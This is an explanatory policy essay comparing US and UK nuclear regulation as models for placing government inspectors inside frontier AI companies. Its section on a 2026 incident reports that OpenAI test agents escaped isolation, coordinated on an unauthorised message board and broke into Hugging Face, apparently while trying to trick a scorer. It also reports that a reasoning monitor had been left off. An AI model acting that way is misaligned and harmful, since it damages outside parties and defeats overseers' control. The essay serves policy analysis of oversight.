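# US and UK Nuclear Regulation as Models for Placing Government Staff Inside AI Developers

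## The two nuclear regulators and the idea of inspectors inside AI companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Britain license nuclear sites, inspect them and, if necessary, stop them from operating. Both have become reference points in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some people who worry about the most capable AI systems want outside staff, perhaps from government, to work permanently inside the companies that build them. The usual example is the NRC inspector with an office at the power plant.

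That picture covers only part of what a nuclear regulator does. "Nuclear-style regulation" can mean a large set of technical rules, a licence that a company must hold before it starts, an official on site while it operates, or the power to shut the site down. A government can adopt any one of these without the others.

### What the NRC and ONR do

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear energy. The NRC now oversees all civilian uses of nuclear material, from power plants and research reactors to medical isotopes and waste. It counted 94 operating power reactors in *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which it completed in August 2025 and published in May 2026.

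A fire at Windscale in Cumbria in 1957 helped persuade the government to set up an independent nuclear inspectorate, which later became part of ONR, according to ONR's *A guide to Nuclear Regulation in the UK* (2016). Britain has only nine operating reactors, at five stations, all run by EDF Energy, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026). *Office for Nuclear Regulation*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, says that ONR has over 600 staff and regulates 36 licensed sites, which also include fuel factories, defence sites and old power stations that their owners are dismantling.

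The US and UK governments are both changing the nuclear regulators that might serve as models for AI. In February 2025 President Trump ended the NRC's exemption from White House review of its planned rules. That November a review led by the economist John Fingleton found British nuclear regulation overly complex and risk-averse, and the government asked for less "gold-plating".

Neither country's regulator runs the plants. Both countries belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that requires each member to ensure that "prime responsibility" for a nuclear installation's safety rests with the licence holder. The NRC accordingly calls the licensee "ultimately responsible", and ONR places the legal responsibility on the "dutyholder", the company that carries the legal duties. In an old brochure for the public, the NRC called the idea that its mission is to manage nuclear plants "far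 from the truth". If an NRC inspector finds a faulty pump, the operator has to fix it, and the inspector checks that the operator has done so. Government staff working inside an AI company on this model would likewise check the company's work, and the company would remain answerable for it.

### Some terms

A regulator can set requirements in two ways. Under prescriptive regulation, it specifies what the operator must do or what measured limit the operator must meet, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. Under goal-setting regulation, it specifies the result and leaves the operator to choose and justify the means, much as a parent might tell a teenager to get home safely and ask to hear the plan.

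ONR describes Britain's regime as generally goal-setting and contrasts it with the more prescriptive regimes of some other countries. The NRC, with its detailed rules, is closer to the prescriptive end. The difference is one of degree, since British law uses both approaches. For example, it caps a radiation worker's dose at 20 millisieverts a year, which is a prescriptive rule, but it also requires employers to restrict exposure as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a goal. The average British radiation worker receives around 1 millisievert a year, and ONR credits the duty to restrict exposure for this. That is ONR's own judgment, because it gives no comparison with what workers would receive under the cap alone. The figure does show that actual doses can be far below the legal limit.

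American usage differs a little. The NRC's *Background and Staff Guidance on Performance-Based Regulation* uses "prescriptive" only for rules about how to do something, and calls a rule "performance-based" if it sets a measurable result and leaves the method open. The NRC's own example of performance-based regulation is its Reactor Oversight Process, which it uses to inspect and grade operating reactors. So the NRC is not purely prescriptive under its own, narrower definition.

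Under a permissioning regime, specified activities may not start or continue until the regulator agrees. A pub, for example, needs a licence from the council before it can sell alcohol. The regulator can give permission in stages. In ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, a hold point is a stage in a project that the operator may not go beyond until ONR agrees, and a large project can have many.

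To get that release, the operator usually submits a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. For example, a scout leader might write a small safety case explaining why a particular stretch of river is safe enough for twelve children, given the canoes and the number of adults. Importantly, the operator makes the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

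ONR defines inspection as the structured gathering of intelligence by watching plant, procedures and work at first hand and by questioning staff. A hygiene officer who reads the thermometer in a restaurant's fridge is doing the same thing on a smaller scale. Most inspectors visit and leave, but a resident inspector, as the NRC's *Resident Inspector* defines the role, works full-time on one plant. Every American nuclear plant site has at least two resident inspectors, with an office there.

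Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials who have wide rights to information and discretion in using them. Banking is the standard example. A supervisor is perhaps most like a head teacher who can walk into any lesson, ask for any pupil's exercise book and decide what needs attention. An inspector normally checks something against a rule, a licence or a safety case, whereas a supervisor can ask how the firm reached a decision even when nobody suspects that it has broken a rule.

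### Four questions for any regime

Most of this vocabulary sorts itself under four questions, which any regime of this kind has to answer somehow:

1. What standard must the operator meet?
2. Who must agree before an activity starts?
3. Who watches while it runs?
4. What happens when something is wrong?

The standards for an American reactor are set largely by the NRC's detailed rules and the plant's own licence, which the NRC must grant before the plant can run. Resident inspectors monitor the plant, with help from visiting specialists in subjects such as fire protection and security. If they find a violation, the NRC can issue a notice, impose a fine, or order changes, including an immediate shutdown.

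A British reactor operator must meet broader goals, which ONR applies through 36 standard licence conditions. It too needs a licence, and then further permission at any hold points in its projects. ONR's inspectors visit the site, and its specialists examine the safety cases in detail. ONR generally prefers persuasion when standards slip, but it can escalate as far as criminal prosecution. The two countries therefore differ most on the first question. On the second, they are closer than the usual contrast between "American rules" and "British goals" suggests, since in both countries nobody may start up a power reactor without the regulator's permission.

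The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. For example, one town could fix the number of lifeguards per swimmer at public pools, let anyone open a pool without permission, carry out no inspections, and fine the owner after an accident. Another town could require only that owners keep swimmers safe, but approve each owner's plan before the pool opens and station an official there every afternoon. That official might have the power to clear the water, or might only be allowed to observe and take notes. The two arrangements would look the same to a passer-by, which is one reason why proposals to "put inspectors in" specify less than they seem to.

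### Frontier developers and the Hugging Face incident

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what it does with a model happens before the public can use it, and some models are never released. The company trains and tests the model, and its staff may use it for tasks such as writing code. This use of a model inside the company, often before any public release, is called internal deployment.

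Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models around the time of release, to see whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. An incident in the summer of 2026 shifted attention to the earlier stages of development.

In July of that year, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, meaning each carried out a long task on a computer by itself. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and ran, during these tests, with weaker safeguards than its public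 products have.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the scale of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. The attack seemed to METR to be mainly a search for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it, rather than an attempt to get money or customer records.

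There had been signs of trouble for weeks. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training runs in May. Late that month, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity, along with internet access that the company had not allowed. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. They had the damaged service rebuilt, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff did not connect the two until 20 July.

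OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI's investigators improved their monitors after the event, when they knew what to look for. OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools.

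A check on finished models before release would have caught none of this, because the main model was not on its way to release, the first signs appeared in training, and the damage came during testing. METR's requests after the incident reflect this. It asked to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour, according to the news site The Decoder. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), promising outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company and citing banking as the precedent.

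It is less obvious that the incident shows a need for an inspector on the premises. OpenAI already had plenty of staff there, and some of them saw the trouble in May, but nobody stopped the tests in response. OpenAI had a partial answer to the third of the four questions and a poor answer to the fourth. An outside inspector with a duty to report and a regulator to call might have done better, but might also have seen a few odd messages in May and thought them as unimportant as OpenAI's managers did in July.

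The investigation that followed is a fair example of what outsiders can do without legal powers. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked at the company's invitation and within dates it chose, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR wrote that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected judgment calls in drafting and editing. NRC inspectors do not have this concern because they do not need a company's invitation.

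People who want government staff embedded in AI companies can therefore mean different things. They may want an inspector based in the building, as the NRC has at nuclear plants, or the inspector's legal powers, or the rules the inspector checks against, or a British-style hold point before a training run begins. Nuclear power has each of these because of how reactors fail and how well engineers understand them. Which do the advocates want, and do those reasons also apply to AI companies?

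## How the NRC licenses reactors through detailed rules

When an NRC inspector finds a broken emergency generator, the plant's licence usually specifies what the company must do. For example, it may allow three days for repairs and require a shutdown if they take longer. The inspector does not have to negotiate that limit, because the company accepted it before the plant started up. The NRC sets much of this detail when it decides whether to license a reactor and on what terms.

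### From the Atomic Energy Act to a licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibits anyone from building or running a commercial reactor without a federal licence. The Act specifies very little engineering, which Congress left to the regulator. Before granting a licence, the regulator must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. Its rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), where each numbered part covers a subject.

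Under 10 CFR Part 50, the older route, a company needs both a construction permit and an operating licence. It first applies for the permit, with a preliminary safety analysis report that describes the site, the early design and how the plant would cope with accidents. Later it applies for the licence, with a final report on the finished design. The drawback is that a company can spend billions of dollars on a plant before it knows whether it may operate it.

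In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which moves more of the decision to the start. The NRC can certify a standard reactor design by writing it into its own rules, and any company may then use the design without reopening most questions about its safety. A combined licence then covers both building and operating the reactor. The company may not operate it until the NRC finds that it has passed a list of inspections, tests and analyses showing that it was built as approved, a requirement that ONR would call a hold point. Only two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, have reached commercial operation through this route, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a large package of rule changes proposed in July 2026.

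On either route, NRC staff compare the application with the Standard Review Plan, a manual that sets out, chapter by chapter, what reviewers should examine and what they should accept. One chapter lists the accidents the applicant must analyse. The manual is guidance rather than law, so an applicant can propose another method but then has to persuade the reviewers that it works. An independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also gives its opinion. The Act requires a hearing before the NRC permits construction, even if nobody objects, and people the plant would affect can ask for a contested hearing.

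The licence includes technical specifications, which are the plant's day-to-day operating limits. They state which equipment must work, how often the company must test it, and how long the reactor may run without it. The three-day limit for a broken generator is one such specification, and an inspector can check compliance by using the logbook to see how long the generator was out of service.

### The emergency core cooling rule

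The rule 10 CFR 50.46 shows how exact the requirements can be. The fuel in an American power reactor is uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay. Emergency pumps must then return water to the fuel before the cladding fails. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which makes the metal brittle, gives off more heat and produces hydrogen, which can explode.

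The text in force in July 2026 appears in the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. It sets five criteria for the cooling system's performance after such a break:

- The calculated temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) anywhere.
- Calculated oxidation must not exceed 17% of the cladding's original thickness at any point.
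- The calculated hydrogen must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- Afterwards, the system must keep the core's temperature acceptably low for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

The word "calculated" matters because the company simulates pipe breaks rather than testing them in a working reactor. It uses an evaluation model, meaning one or more computer programs together with all their assumptions and input values. The company simulates breaks of different sizes in different places, up to one that completely severs the largest pipe in the cooling system, and must run enough cases to be confident that it has found the worst.

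The company can build the model in two ways. The first is to simulate the accident realistically, compare the model with experiments and estimate the uncertainty. There must then be a "high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. The second is to follow an appendix to the rules that lists the features a model must have.

Suppose the worst case comes out at 2,110°F, 90 degrees below the limit. The company then finds two errors in its model. Correcting one raises the temperature by 30 degrees and correcting the other lowers it by 25, so the new result is 2,115°F and the plant still complies. But the rule adds the sizes of the corrections, regardless of direction. The total is 55 degrees, above the threshold of 50, so the company must report the errors to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. It can leave smaller errors for an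 annual report.

Now suppose a single correction adds 100 degrees. The calculated temperature becomes 2,210°F and the plant no longer complies, even though no pipe has broken and nothing in the plant has physically changed. The company must report the failure and propose immediate steps to comply, and the NRC can restrict the reactor's operation if the company's evaluations do not meet the rule.

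This standard is demanding and fairly easy to enforce. An inspector and a plant manager can disagree for years about whether a plant is "safe enough", but both can see that 2,210 exceeds the limit of 2,200. They can still disagree about the model, which requires most of the expertise.

The weakness is that the number can stay in force after the science behind it has changed. The rule dates from January 1974. Researchers later found more ways that cladding becomes brittle in this kind of accident, and in 2014 the NRC proposed new criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. In 2016 Victor McCree, the NRC's senior staff official, asked the commissioners to approve a final version in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. Yet the rule's text as of July 2026 lists no amendment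 since 2007.

Outsiders have also challenged the limits. Mark Edward Leyse disputed them using data from experiments on bundles of fuel rods, and the NRC rejected both resulting petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. In 2022, Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to remove the temperature and oxidation limits.

### The licensing basis and the 50.59 test

The cooling rule is one of many that apply to a plant. These rules, the licence, the safety analysis report and the company's written commitments make up the plant's licensing basis. The plant must comply with this basis, and inspectors check that it does.

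A licensing basis grows over time. After operating experience and risk studies showed that the original list of accidents was too short, the NRC added requirements for a total loss of alternating-current power and for a reactor that fails to shut down automatically. It also makes parts of industry codes legally binding by referencing them in its rules. Each plant also accumulates its own licence amendments and exemptions. Two reactors of the same design can therefore have different licensing bases, and an inspector who moves from one to the other has to learn the new one.

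Plants also change as companies replace valves, rewrite procedures and install new electronics. The NRC could not approve every change, but the Atomic Energy Act requires a licence amendment for significant ones, which the NRC defines through a test in 10 CFR 50.59.

Under that test, the company may go ahead without asking the NRC if the change does not alter the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. For example, the change must not more than minimally increase how often an accident would happen or how likely important equipment is to malfunction, and it must not make a new type of accident possible.

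A company that wants to replace an old valve can do so without asking the NRC if the new one is just as reliable and fails in the same way, as long as it keeps a written record of its reasoning. If the old valve could only fail shut and the new one could also fail open, with a result that the safety report doesn't cover, the company probably needs the NRC's approval first. The company applies this test itself and inspectors can examine its reasoning afterwards, so even in this heavily regulated industry, companies make many of the decisions about when to ask permission.

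Under one of the eight criteria, a company generally needs NRC approval to depart from an analytical method in its safety report, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same" or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. This makes it hard for a company to try one computer model after another until the calculated temperature falls below the limit. But a company may also need a licence amendment to adopt a better model, which the NRC now considers an unnecessary burden.

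### How prescriptive the NRC is

The cooling rule is prescriptive in that it fixes limits, but it does not specify the number or location of pumps, and two of its five criteria contain no number. The NRC has not used the word "prescriptive" consistently. Its older, narrower definition covers only rules about how to do something. Under that definition, the 2,200°F limit looks performance-based, and only the appendix of required model features looks prescriptive. In its July 2026 proposal, however, the NRC uses "prescriptive" for numerical limits on temperature, pressure and dose.

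Some NRC requirements are much closer to goals. The five cooling criteria implement a broader design criterion that requires only adequate emergency cooling. Under the Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, a company sets goals for its important equipment, monitors the results and takes corrective action when the equipment falls short. The NRC judges whether maintenance works but does not set the schedule for tasks such as greasing bearings.

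Other rules are risk-informed, which means they use estimates of how likely different chains of failures are and how bad the results would be. Companies can choose a fire protection standard of this kind, and the NRC also uses risk estimates when grading inspection findings.

Part 53, which the NRC published in March 2026, goes further by offering a new licensing route for any type of reactor that relies much more on the applicant's own risk analysis. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), calls it less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, which remain available. *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, advises applicants to start work early on their "safety cases", the British term. "Prescriptive" is therefore a fair description of the rules that most American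 reactors run under, but not of Part 53.

### What the detail buys and what it costs

Detailed rules make the regulator more predictable. Once the NRC has certified a design, its staff do not review that design again each time a company applies to build it, and opponents cannot contest it in the hearing. The rules also help the NRC treat companies alike. Every reactor under the cooling rule faces the same temperature limit, whether its owner is large or small. In 1999 the NRC rewrote its test for plant changes, partly because companies were applying the older, vaguer criteria inconsistently.

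But the rules are slow to write. Part 53 took nearly six years and dozens of public meetings, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Critics complain that the NRC has not substantially updated its quality assurance criteria since 1970, so the criteria do not explicitly cover software or 3D printing.

The rules are also written for familiar reactor designs. The cooling rule applies to water-cooled reactors with uranium oxide fuel in tubes made of one of two named zirconium alloys. The Standard Review Plan's list of accidents suits large water-cooled reactors, and the NRC concedes that it can have "limited applicability" to other designs. A company with a different reactor often has to ask for exemptions. In the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, NRC official Mike Franovich called regulating this way "inherently inefficient".

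The Vogtle plant is the main evidence that the NRC's rules can become absurdly detailed. Its builder needed nearly 200 licence amendments during construction. It had to request some of them to change material with little or no importance to safety, including entries in a bibliography, because the NRC had classified the whole document as information that nobody could alter without approval. However, the number of amendments does not measure how much time or money the process took. Staff of the plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, told a public meeting in 2023 that the existing requirements for this class of information were "not overly burdensome", although the company would benefit from using a similar process for changes at all its plants.

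### Executive Order 14300 and the new rules

The NRC is rewriting most of its rulebook, so anyone who cites it as a model must now specify whether they mean the old rules or the new ones. President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, giving the agency 18 months to finish. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the new rules must balance safety concerns against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security. They must also give the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep running. An official summary of *Executive Order 14300* adds that the NRC must cut staff and create a fast route for small reactors. The order also restricts when the NRC may demand design changes during construction and directs it to concentrate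 on "credible, realistic risks".

The 18 months ended in November 2026, before the NRC had finished the rulemaking. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance compiled from the NRC's schedule on 1 September, lists more than a dozen final rules for 2027, including the main changes to reactor licensing.

By late 2026 the NRC had completed several smaller changes. In May a final rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), loosened how the NRC conducts the hearings the Act requires. In October the agency allowed applicants to rely on test data from reactors sponsored by the Energy and War departments. This was the first major change to its reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still identify differences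 between the test and commercial reactors that could affect safety. In November the NRC announced that its independent advisory committee would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Part 53 belongs to an earlier reform that Congress required in a 2019 law.

The larger changes were still proposals. The July package is 553 pages long and combines 17 measures, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. One would let companies propose their own criteria instead of fixed numerical limits, without asking for an exemption. Another would let companies use risk estimates in the 50.59 test to show that a change makes an accident only minimally more likely. A company could also adopt new analytical methods without prior approval if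 the NRC had approved its programme for checking them. In effect, the NRC would review how a company checks its methods and let the company decide whether each new one passes.

Renewed licences could last 40 years instead of 20. A further package in September included cuts to routine reporting and new procedures for imposing requirements on existing plants (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

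The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* begins its case for reform by noting that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, and only a fraction of that number since. This is weak evidence against the rules, because electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1970s, borrowing became expensive and the Three Mile Island accident frightened the public. The NRC also cannot authorise a reactor that nobody applies to build.

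The more convincing argument is that developers of new designs must either satisfy rules written for a different kind of reactor or request exemptions one at a time. The NRC estimates that the July package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion in total, or about $800 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year.

The main argument against the changes is that they remove checks whose value shows only when something goes wrong. For example, the NRC proposes to relax control over some certified design information once a plant reaches full power. The agency noticed that, under its existing test for changes, a company might then alter certain equipment for severe accidents, or at worst take it out of service permanently, without asking the NRC. It proposes to close that gap by extending the test to all severe accidents. The agency caught this problem, but a revision of this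 size gives its staff many similar ones to find, with fewer people and a deadline.

Parts of the overhaul replace prescriptive rules with goals, but in radiation protection the NRC proposes the reverse. American employers must currently keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when they are already below the legal limit. The NRC wants to drop that duty and rely on explicit limits and thresholds to reduce "subjectivity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* (2026). ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) describes ALARA as a foundational principle that has minimised Americans' exposure for 50 years and that other countries have adopted.

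British experience gives the critics some support, since ONR credits a similar duty with keeping average doses far below the legal limit. If the NRC keeps its limits but drops the duty, employers whose workers are already below the limits will have much less legal reason to reduce doses further.

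## How the UK regulator sets goals and grants permissions

Britain's counterpart to the American duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which the NRC wants to drop, covers every kind of risk at work. It serves much of the purpose that detailed rules serve in the United States. To satisfy ONR, an operator usually has to show that it could not reasonably do more to reduce risk, even if it already meets a numerical standard.

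### From the 1965 Act to a site licence

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a licence from ONR, and ONR can attach conditions to the licence in the interests of safety. ONR has discretion over which conditions are necessary, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a briefing from 39 Essex Chambers, a London barristers' chambers. The other important statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, requires every employer in Great Britain, including nuclear operators, to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable".

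A company applies for a licence by sending ONR a dossier about the site, its own organisation and its plans. According to ONR's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR mainly judges at this stage whether the company can manage safety and whether the site is suitable. ONR can grant the licence once the company has shown both, even if its full pre-construction safety report is not yet ready. Before granting the licence, ONR may want to see a period of "shadow working", in which the company runs itself as if it already held a licence.

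A company that ONR turns down has no statutory right of appeal. It can revise its application and try again, request a review of the process, or ask a court to review the decision.

A British site licence mainly establishes who is responsible for the site and gives ONR the powers to control what happens there afterwards, whereas an American operating licence contains many of the plant's technical limits.

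### How a licence condition works

ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, on subjects from fences to decommissioning. Most set goals. For example, condition 10, as printed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the company to "make and implement adequate arrangements for suitable training" for everyone on site whose responsibilities may affect safety. It sets no syllabus, minimum hours or pass mark.

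The company supplies that detail. It might decide that control-room staff need two weeks in a simulator each year, with a test at the end. ONR can require the company to submit these arrangements for approval, and the company may not then change them without ONR's approval. ONR inspects both the arrangements and how well the company carries them out. An inspector might find that the training programme is too weak, or that it is good but half the staff have skipped it.

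A British nuclear plant has many detailed rules, but the company writes most of them. Inspectors still have specific things to check, but they first have to learn what that company has committed to.

A few conditions are quite prescriptive. Condition 13 requires the company to have a nuclear safety committee to advise it. The committee must have at least seven members, and at least five must attend each meeting, including one who is independent of the company's operations. The company must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days, and must tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice. ONR can therefore find out about a disagreement inside the company without having its own staff at the meetings.

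### What "reasonably practicable" means

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable". ONR relies on a 1949 coal mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it. As ONR applies the test, a company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the money, time or trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The industry calls the result "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

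Suppose a plant with 20 years left to run has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a flood that would cause £10 billion of harm. The expected harm is £100,000 a year, or £2 million over the plant's remaining life if future harm counts the same as present harm. A £9 million flood wall would eliminate the risk. The wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it costs four and a half times the expected harm it would prevent.

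Under gross disproportion, the company multiplies the benefit by a factor before comparing it with the cost. ONR's guidance mentions factors from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high risks. With a factor of 2, the company would have to spend up to £4 million, so it could refuse to build the wall. A factor of 10 would raise that limit to £20 million, and the company would have to build it.

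In practice, almost nobody in the nuclear industry does this calculation. Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016), in *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, a study ONR commissioned from the consultancy NERA, looked hard for cost-benefit analyses in ONR's decisions and found only one, which had little influence. Inspectors and companies usually rely on "relevant good practice", the standards and methods that well-run plants already follow. Where none exists, they use professional judgment. Anyone applying the same test to AI would have less good practice to rely on, because AI companies have had much less time to settle on it.

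The legal basis is also less secure than ONR's guidance suggests. In 1954 the House of Lords considered the same phrase and referred to measures that were "disproportionate", not "grossly disproportionate". In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 case about hearing loss, Lord Mance called a requirement for "substantial disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, although Lord Kerr, dissenting, endorsed the older test. Radov and colleagues point out that Asquith probably had a much lower value of life in mind than governments use now. A cost that would have seemed grossly disproportionate in 1949 could therefore seem proportionate today.

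### The Safety Assessment Principles

Inspectors judge a safety case using the Safety Assessment Principles, a set of expectations that ONR publishes for its own staff. Like the NRC's Standard Review Plan, most of the principles are guidance, not law. One principle in the draft of a new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), is that a safety case should identify areas of uncertainty and make cautious enough assumptions about them. Inspectors choose which principles suit the plant they are assessing. A company can propose a different approach if it achieves equivalent safety.

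Some of the principles set numerical levels, usually in pairs. The 2014 edition sets two for the yearly radiation dose that anyone outside the site may receive from a plant's normal operation. The upper level, called the Basic Safety Level, is 1 millisievert, which is also the legal limit for the public. The lower level, called the Basic Safety Objective, is 0.02 millisieverts. Between the two, the company has to show that it has reduced the dose as far as is reasonably practicable. Below the objective, inspectors would normally move on to other issues.

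The British government has called the 0.02 figure "overly conservative", since the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. In July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed raising it to 0.1 and renaming it a Regulatory Focus Level. Under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant is below the new level, and companies should not treat it as a target.

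If a plant gives its nearest neighbour 0.05 millisieverts a year, an inspector could question that dose under the 2014 figures but should not under the new ones. The company's legal duty would not change. Government lawyers have advised that courts would look for gross disproportion even when the risk is very low, as long as it is "more than fanciful". The company might therefore have a duty that its regulator has decided not to enforce.

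### Consent, approval and ONR's other instruments

The licence conditions give ONR six formal powers, which it calls primary powers. Five of them control what the company does and how:

- **Specification:** ONR picks out something for closer control. It can specify, for example, that a certain modification may not start without its consent.
- **Consent:** ONR lets the company take a step that the condition would otherwise block.
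- **Approval:** ONR accepts a document or arrangement, which the company may not then change by itself.
- **Direction:** ONR gives an order, for example to halt a modification that is already under way.
- **Agreement:** ONR concedes a particular course of action that a condition allows only if ONR agrees.

The sixth power, notification, can be as forceful as the others. If ONR notifies the company that it considers someone unfit to supervise operations that affect safety, the company must remove that person from the role. Disobeying a primary power is a criminal offence.

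ONR finds its primary powers inflexible and often unnecessary, so it also uses what it calls derived powers. A company can commit in its written arrangements to wait for ONR's agreement before certain steps. For less important steps, ONR can give this agreement by e-mail or in the minutes of a meeting. Derived powers have no statutory basis, but they work because ONR can use its primary powers if the company ignores them. An AI company's promise to wait for an outside evaluator's agreement would be much like a derived power, except that the evaluator would have no primary power to fall back on.

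### A new reactor's hold points

When a company wants to build a reactor type new to Britain, the designer can first ask ONR for a generic design assessment, which covers the design without tying it to a site. The assessment is voluntary, but the company can reuse the work in its own safety case. The company then obtains a site licence and can begin preparing the ground.

The first hold point typically comes before the company pours structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety. The company submits a pre-construction safety report for that site, and ONR gives permission if it finds the report adequate. Later hold points usually come before the company brings nuclear fuel onto the site for commissioning and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Each requires a safety case for the next step. ONR advises companies to allow about three months for a decision,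 though a complicated or weak submission can take longer.

ONR sets the first of these hold points at the concrete stage, even though concrete is not radioactive, because it wants to judge the design while the company can still alter it. Once the foundations are built, the company has fewer options and can more easily argue that a change would cost too much. Similar reasoning would favour putting an AI hold point before a training run, if mistakes made in training are expensive to undo later.

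Hinkley Point C in Somerset shows how slow the process can be when the two sides disagree. The Fukushima accident in 2011 changed expert opinion about how to limit pressure inside a reactor's containment building during a severe accident. One method is a filtered vent, which lets gas out through filters before the pressure can damage the building. ONR required NNB GenCo, the EDF subsidiary building the plant, to show that good practice did not require one. The company planned blanked-off pipework and space for a filter so that it could add a vent later.

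Settling the question took three years, although ONR spent only about three months assessing the final safety case, according to Radov and colleagues. Before that, the company had to analyse some chains of events with a probability of around one in a billion per year, and felt that ONR was asking it to prove a negative. Some of ONR's specialists insisted to the end that the plant needed the vent. This account comes largely from the company, and the economists admitted they could give only a superficial view of it. Still, it suggests that a goal-setting regulator needs a good way to end arguments, because neither side can point to a rule that settles them.

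### The same valve under American and British rules

Under the American 50.59 test, a company replacing a valve probably needs a licence amendment if the new valve could fail with a result that the company's safety report does not cover. In Britain, the company follows its own procedure, written under licence condition 22. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors published in April 2026, describes what such a procedure should contain. The company first classifies the change by how much harm it could do if designed or installed badly, generally assuming that no other safety system works. A typical procedure has four categories. Changes in the top category, such as one that could give someone outside the site a dose above 5 millisieverts, usually need ONR's approval in advance. The company normally informs ONR about changes in the second category but does not need to send it those in the third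 or fourth.

The company then writes a safety justification for the valve. Its own engineers review it, and if the change is more significant, an independent assessor and the nuclear safety committee review it too. ONR can add a hold point at any stage or halt the work.

| | United States (50.59) | Britain (condition 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the analysis? | The company | The company |
| Who decides whether the regulator must agree first? | The company, using eight criteria in the NRC's rule | The company, using its own categories, though ONR can step in |
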